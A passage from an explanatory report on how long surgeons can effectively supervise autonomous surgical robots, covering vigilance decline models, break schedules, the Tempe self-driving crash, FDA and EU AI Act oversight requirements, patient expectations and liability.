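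In an autonomous phase, a pause after three to four hours would come far too late, because detection can start to fall within the first half hour of monitoring. The team could instead pause after each row of stitches, with the robot holding nothing under tension. The surgeon would inspect the finished stitches, state what the robot will do next and name the most likely problem. This could restore the surgeon's faded understanding of the operation, and perhaps some ability to detect faults.

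If pauses came too often, the team might recite the answers without looking. A surgeon who expects an inspection in ten minutes may also watch less closely until then. That would do little harm if the inspection caught a loose stitch in time to replace it, but an inspection could not undo a cut through the wrong tube.

### A second person sharing the watch

Two people watching the same stitches should catch more faults than one, but each may relax because the other is there, which would reduce the gain. If each catches 80% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 96%. If both fell to 55%, the pair would catch about 80%, no better than one careful surgeon. Their misses are also likely to be related, because both will have seen the same robot perform well for months and will struggle with the same poor view.

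In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) had ten pairs of people share supervision of a nursing robot that collected medicines, with one person in the room and the other at a remote screen. Both solved sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help. The pairs fixed 85% of failures within the time limit when software assigned each one to the person better placed to fix it, compared with 69% when it assigned them at random.

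The study by Genua and colleagues supports deciding beforehand who will do what in an emergency. For example, the surgeon at the console might stop the robot and take the grips while the assistant prepares to press on a bleeding vessel. But the software named one person for every failure in both conditions, so the study did not test what happens when responsibility is unclear. The robot also announced its failures, so nobody had to notice them.

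Giving two watchers different things to watch can keep them from relying on each other. The surgeon could follow the needle while a colleague follows the robot's arms, the patient and the wider view. Each would be solely responsible for something, but the needle would again have only one watcher. Showing each person where the other is looking might reveal what nobody is watching. Takács and Haidegger describe two studies in which trainees learned robotic surgery better when they could see where an expert was looking. But a visible gaze point could also draw both watchers to the same spot.

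The hospital also has to be able to spare the second watcher. Engineers often justify autonomous surgery by pointing to a shortage of surgeons, and assigning two surgeons to each robot would make the shortage worse. A trainee would be easier to find, but might hesitate to stop a robot that a senior surgeon seems happy with.

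## How long a surgeon can be expected to watch

A hospital that lets a robot suture for an hour has to decide how long one surgeon may watch before taking a break or handing over to a colleague. The evidence does not support a single time limit. The right limit depends on how often the robot makes mistakes, how much harm a missed mistake does, how much warning the surgeon gets, and how quickly the surgeon becomes worse at spotting mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly this decline happens in surgeons supervising a long autonomous phase.

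### Calculating missed faults

The expected number of missed faults in a watch of T minutes is

M(T) = ∫₀ᵀ r[1 − H(t)] dt

where r is the number of faults per minute and H(t) is the chance that the surgeon detects a fault t minutes into the watch. At each moment, the formula multiplies the fault rate by the chance of missing a fault. It then adds up the results over the whole watch.

In a hypothetical case, H falls evenly from 0.95 to 0.80 over 30 minutes and then stays flat. The surgeon's chance of missing a fault rises from 5% to 20%, and the average share missed over the half hour is 12.5%. Over a full hour the average is 16.25%, because the surgeon misses 20% of faults throughout the second half hour. If something fully restored the surgeon's attention every 15 minutes, the average would be 8.75%.

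The number of faults a surgeon misses depends on both these shares and the robot's fault rate. If the robot makes one fault every ten hours, 1,000 hour-long phases will contain about 100 faults. The surgeon would miss about 16 of them without breaks to restore attention and about 9 with them. With a robot ten times as reliable, the surgeon would miss fewer than two even without breaks, if rarer faults were no harder to catch.

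The formula treats all faults as equally harmful, but a clip on the wrong tube can do far more damage than a loose stitch. A hospital could therefore allow a longer watch over suturing than over clipping, even with the same robot and the same surgeon.

A surgeon has to notice an error early enough to prevent the injury. Slowing the robot near vessels would give the surgeon more time to react, which would raise the chance of catching an error in time at every point in the watch. This might prevent more injuries than shortening the watch would.

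Researchers disagree about when detection falls, and the value of a break depends heavily on that timing. The table applies the formula to four possible patterns of decline.

| How detection changes | Missed in an unbroken hour | Missed with full recovery every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 95% to 80% in the first 15 minutes, then stays flat | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| Falls from 95% to 80% in the first 30 minutes, then stays flat | 16.25% | 8.75% |
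| Stays at 95% for 45 minutes, then falls by half a percentage point a minute | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Is 39% from the start and stays there | 61% | 61% |

The early fall in the first row resembles the pattern that McWilliams and Ward describe, while the late fall in the third is closer to the one seen in students supervising drones. The figure in the last row comes from the surgeons who judged incorrect cutting lines in Morais's experiment. If supervising surgeons performed that badly from the start, limiting how long they watch would achieve nothing, and the hospital would need a better way of showing them the fault.

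Today's autonomous phases on soft tissue are mostly too short for monitoring fatigue to matter much. In the 30-minute example, the surgeon would miss 6.25% of faults during a five-minute gallbladder run and 8.5% during 14 minutes of stitching. However, a surgeon might supervise several such phases in one operation and may not fully recover in the few minutes between them.

### What a break has to achieve

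The figure of 8.75% assumes that each break returns the surgeon to the alertness they had at the start. Suppose instead that a break restores only part of the detection lost so far, after which detection falls at the same speed as before until it reaches 80% again. With a break every 15 minutes, the results for an hour of watching are:

| Share of the loss that each break restores | Average share of faults missed |
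|---|---|
| None | 16.25% |
| A quarter | 15.1% |
| Half | 12.7% |
| All | 8.75% |

A break that restores a quarter of the loss prevents very few missed faults. One that restores half does much better in the first hour, but its benefit shrinks as the unrecovered loss builds up. If the watch continued for several hours, the average would approach 16.25%, compared with 20% for a surgeon who took no breaks.

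Mackworth's watchers recovered completely after half an hour away from the clock, but Helton and Russell doubted that very short interruptions help. A hospital that wanted full recovery might therefore need two surgeons to take turns, each resting while the other watched. Stopping the robot for half an hour instead would keep the patient under anaesthesia longer.

Breaks can also do harm. A colleague who takes over the watch may not know which stitch looked weak, and a robot that stops and restarts may pull on the tissue. Let k be the harm from one break, measured as the number of minutes of completely unwatched operation that would do the same harm. If each break fully restores attention, the average harm per minute in the 30-minute example is

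0.05 + 0.0025T + k/T

for intervals of up to 30 minutes, where T is the time between breaks. The first two terms are the average share of faults missed, and the third spreads the harm from the break over the interval. The total is lowest when T = 20√k. If a break does as much harm as one unwatched minute, the best interval is 20 minutes. If it does a quarter as much, the best interval is 10 minutes.

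Once k exceeds 2.25, breaks are not worthwhile at any interval. Detection stops falling after 30 minutes, so even a break that restores it completely prevents only as many missed faults as would occur in 2.25 minutes with no one watching. The best policy in this example is therefore either a limit of 30 minutes or less, or no limit at all. A small change in the estimated risk of a break could change which of the two a hospital should choose.

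If the robot has one fault in ten hours, the chance of a fault in any 2.25 minutes is 1 in 267. Changing the watcher is worthwhile only if the change causes equally serious harm less often than that. If the robot became ten times as reliable, the threshold would be 1 in 2,667. A change made during a pause, with no tissue under tension, might well be that safe, but it might not be if the two surgeons hurry.

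The calculation assumes a constant fault rate, but faults are probably more common where the anatomy is unusual or the tissue is fragile. A break just before those parts of the operation would prevent more missed faults than one at a fixed time.

### Limits in other jobs

Other industries have set time limits for people who watch for rare events or supervise automation, and the limits differ greatly.

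| Job | Time limit | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Airport X-ray screener | Normally 20 minutes of continuous images, then at least 10 minutes away from them | A 2015 EU regulation on aviation security |
| Air traffic controller | Two hours, with breaks totalling at least 30 minutes | The UK Civil Aviation Authority |
| Airline pilot in a crew of two | Eight or nine hours of flying, depending on the start time | US federal aviation rules |

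The screener's visual task is the most like a supervising surgeon's, because both look at one picture after another for a fault that seldom appears. The screening limit applies only when the images arrive continuously, as they would for a surgeon watching a row of stitches. But a screener looks for hidden objects in still pictures and does not have to take over from a machine.

A pilot's supervision is closer to a surgeon's, since an autopilot flies for most of the journey and the pilot must be able to take control. The nine-hour limit for pilots is much longer, but it does not show that one person can watch closely for that long, because two pilots share the work, alarms signal many faults, and there is often time to think at cruising altitude. The rules on flying hours also mainly address tiredness from long duty and lost sleep, not passive fatigue.

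An industry can adopt a time limit because it is easy to staff, so these rules are weak evidence of when detection starts to decline. They do show that employers can organise work around short watches. Airports can rotate screeners every 20 minutes because several work side by side, but to relieve a surgeon, a hospital would need a second one who already knew the patient and the plan.

Fifteen to 20 minutes might be a cautious starting point for a phase in which a surgeon must catch silent failures, but it would be a guess based on the screeners' rule and UDV's advice for Level 3 drivers.

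### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows the risk of having a person supervise automation alone. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path.

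The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

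The crash is poor evidence for a limit of 19 minutes or any other specific limit. The operator was distracted from early in the trip, so her detection did not simply decline with time on task. A surgeon at a console would also find it harder to watch a phone unnoticed. The way Uber organised the work is a better comparison. Uber relied on one operator to catch what the software missed, removed the colleague who might have noticed her inattention, and knew little about how closely she was watching.

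A hospital could make the same mistake after a run of successful operations and remove the second watcher as an unnecessary expense. The remaining surgeon would also have less reason to watch, because the robot had performed well.

### What regulators ask of a supervisor

The FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. Its 50 pages cover subjects including control delays, the surgeon's view, software, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The draft applies to remote-controlled robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). It excludes autonomous robots, although the FDA thinks some of the recommendations may be relevant to them.

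Neither account mentions a limit on how long a surgeon can watch or a test of the surgeon's attention. This is unsurprising because the guidance covers robots that surgeons control by hand, and those surgeons have little opportunity to develop passive fatigue.

The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. In its notice, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency said it wanted to learn about users' experience and exchange ideas that could help it weigh benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical questions and future policy among the planned topics. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. The workshop was a forum for discussion, so it probably did not produce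 a binding limit on supervision.

That August, Agler (2026), an FDA official, had already warned in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* that people who interact less with a device may lose awareness of the patient and the machine. She also warned that a machine could carry out an error before anyone could interrupt it. She listed fewer errors from fatigue as a possible benefit.

Agler lists human factors testing, which examines how people use a device, as one way to reduce such risks. For a surgical robot, a useful test would last as long as the longest autonomous phase the manufacturer wants to sell. Surgeons would supervise a simulation in which a fault occurs either early or late, and the manufacturer would compare how many early and late faults they caught.

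Such a test would need about 150 surgeons. Researchers would need about 75 early faults and 75 late ones to have a four in five chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 80% in the share of faults that surgeons notice, and each surgeon should face only one fault so that faults stay rare. Collecting the same number of faults from real operations would take about 1,500 hours at one fault in ten hours, and someone would have to review the recordings to find the faults that surgeons missed.

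Manufacturers may want to know how much weight the FDA would give to simulations. In RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups ask the agency to address questions about evaluating robots by simulation and animal testing. Their comments concern the September draft guidance, but the FDA's answer would also affect tests of how surgeons supervise robots.

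Even with good data, the FDA might not be the right body to limit how long a surgeon watches. *Medical robotics* (Yang, 2017) points out that the FDA regulates medical devices, while medical societies oversee the practice of medicine. The FDA could perhaps require a label to state the longest phase the manufacturer tested with human supervisors. A society or hospital would be better placed to decide how often surgeons rotate and what else they may do while watching.

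European law says more about the supervisor. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, a category that would include the AI in most autonomous surgical robots. The system's design must allow the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
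- disregard or override its output;
- stop it in a safe state.

*Workshop at ICRA 2024* describes the EU AI Act as requiring continuous human supervision and the ability to stop or modify the system. That is stricter than the wording of Article 14, which requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. An automatic detector with scheduled inspections might satisfy the article in a low-risk phase. When a robot is cutting near an artery, anything less than close watching seems unlikely to be effective.

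Article 14 does not specify how many minutes a surgeon can be expected to watch. But a manufacturer would struggle to call oversight effective if its own tests showed that surgeons missed many more faults after half an hour of monitoring. The requirement for a safe stop also matters because a frozen arm may keep pulling on tissue.

The version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. Under either timetable, makers of surgical robots did not yet have to comply in December 2026.

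### What patients expect

Patients seem to expect more of surgeons than any regulator has specified. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present even while the robot operated. Participants also expected the surgeon to stay actively involved throughout, oversee decisions and step in if necessary.

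Of the 50 patients, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have a semi-autonomous operation. Many were willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14% were willing to let it make decisions that could leave them disabled. About three-quarters wanted to know, before agreeing to the operation, how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure.

Some participants feared that surgeons would come to depend on the robot and lose the skill to finish by hand. One worried that a glitch might make it "too late for the surgeon to correct". Participants also commonly hoped that the robot would leave surgeons less tired. One man, who had been fifth or sixth on a surgeon's list for the day, saw the robot as a way to avoid a worn-out surgeon.

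Research on passive fatigue gives reason to doubt that a surgeon who does less work will remain fully attentive for the whole operation, as these patients hoped. A surgeon can promise to be in the room, but promising to notice every fault for an hour would be misleading. It would be more honest to tell patients how long the autonomous phase lasts, who will be watching and what happens if that person misses something.

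The interviews are better evidence of the range of patients' concerns than of how common those concerns are. Fewer than one in ten of the people Wu and colleagues contacted took part, and all came from one hospital. The interviewers also began by describing several benefits of the robots, which may have encouraged hopeful answers. But everyone interviewed expected a surgeon to be present, and a hospital that planned to have one surgeon supervise robots in several rooms would have to tell patients so.

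### Who is responsible for a lapse

One view is that a surgeon who agrees to supervise a robot can fairly be held responsible for watching it. The patient is unconscious and has to rely on someone. The surgeon understands the operation, has the authority to stop the robot and can refuse to start an autonomous phase when too tired. SAGES (2025), the surgical society, warns that autonomous systems could make life-threatening errors without human oversight. Patients would lose some of the protection that oversight provides if nobody had to answer for poor supervision.

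This argument is strongest for things the surgeon chooses. A surgeon can decide not to read messages during an autonomous phase, not to teach a trainee while the robot is near a vessel, and not to skip a planned pause. In Tempe, the operator chose to look at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber.

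The opposing view is that a design which needs constant vigilance is at fault, because its makers can predict that people will not provide it. Surgeons cannot keep their detection rate at 95% by deciding to, and studies of drivers suggest that surgeons may not notice when it falls. Punishing a surgeon for missing a fault would not change the equipment the next surgeon uses or how long that surgeon has to watch.

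Treating every missed fault as negligence could be unfair, because every surgeon who used the robot in the invented example would eventually be found negligent. A surgeon who supervised it for 200 hours a year would encounter about 20 faults and, watching for an hour at a time, would miss about three. Even a surgeon who kept detecting 95% of faults would miss about one a year.

Defenders of supervision can argue that medicine already depends on attention that sometimes fails. Anaesthetists watch patients for hours, and nobody concludes that anaesthesia is badly designed. Banning every robot that needed watching would also rule out robots that made operations safer overall. But an anaesthetist adjusts drugs, works with alarms and often has time to correct a problem. Safety depends far more on the watcher when a robot can fail silently and cut an artery within seconds.

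It therefore seems fairer to judge a design by what happens when the surgeon misses a fault. If one lapse leads directly to a serious injury that the manufacturer could have prevented by slowing the robot or adding an independent check, the manufacturer deserves much of the blame. If the hospital scheduled a two-hour watch with no relief, it shares the blame. A surgeon who ignored the screen to answer messages would be at fault in either case.

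*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) argues that as robots become more autonomous, surgeons, support staff and manufacturers increasingly share the work of performing and overseeing an operation. This makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Each party might assume that another is dealing with the surgeon's fatigue.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", standard terms for dividing responsibilities, modelled on those that international traders use. Such terms could settle before an operation how long the surgeon may watch, who provides relief and who checks that the alarms work. They also want a standard system for reporting harmful events. If each report recorded how long the surgeon had been watching, hospitals could begin to find out whether surgeons miss more faults the longer they watch. Hospitals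 would also need to know how long surgeons watched in operations without harm, since a cluster of reports at 40 minutes might only mean that most phases last that long.
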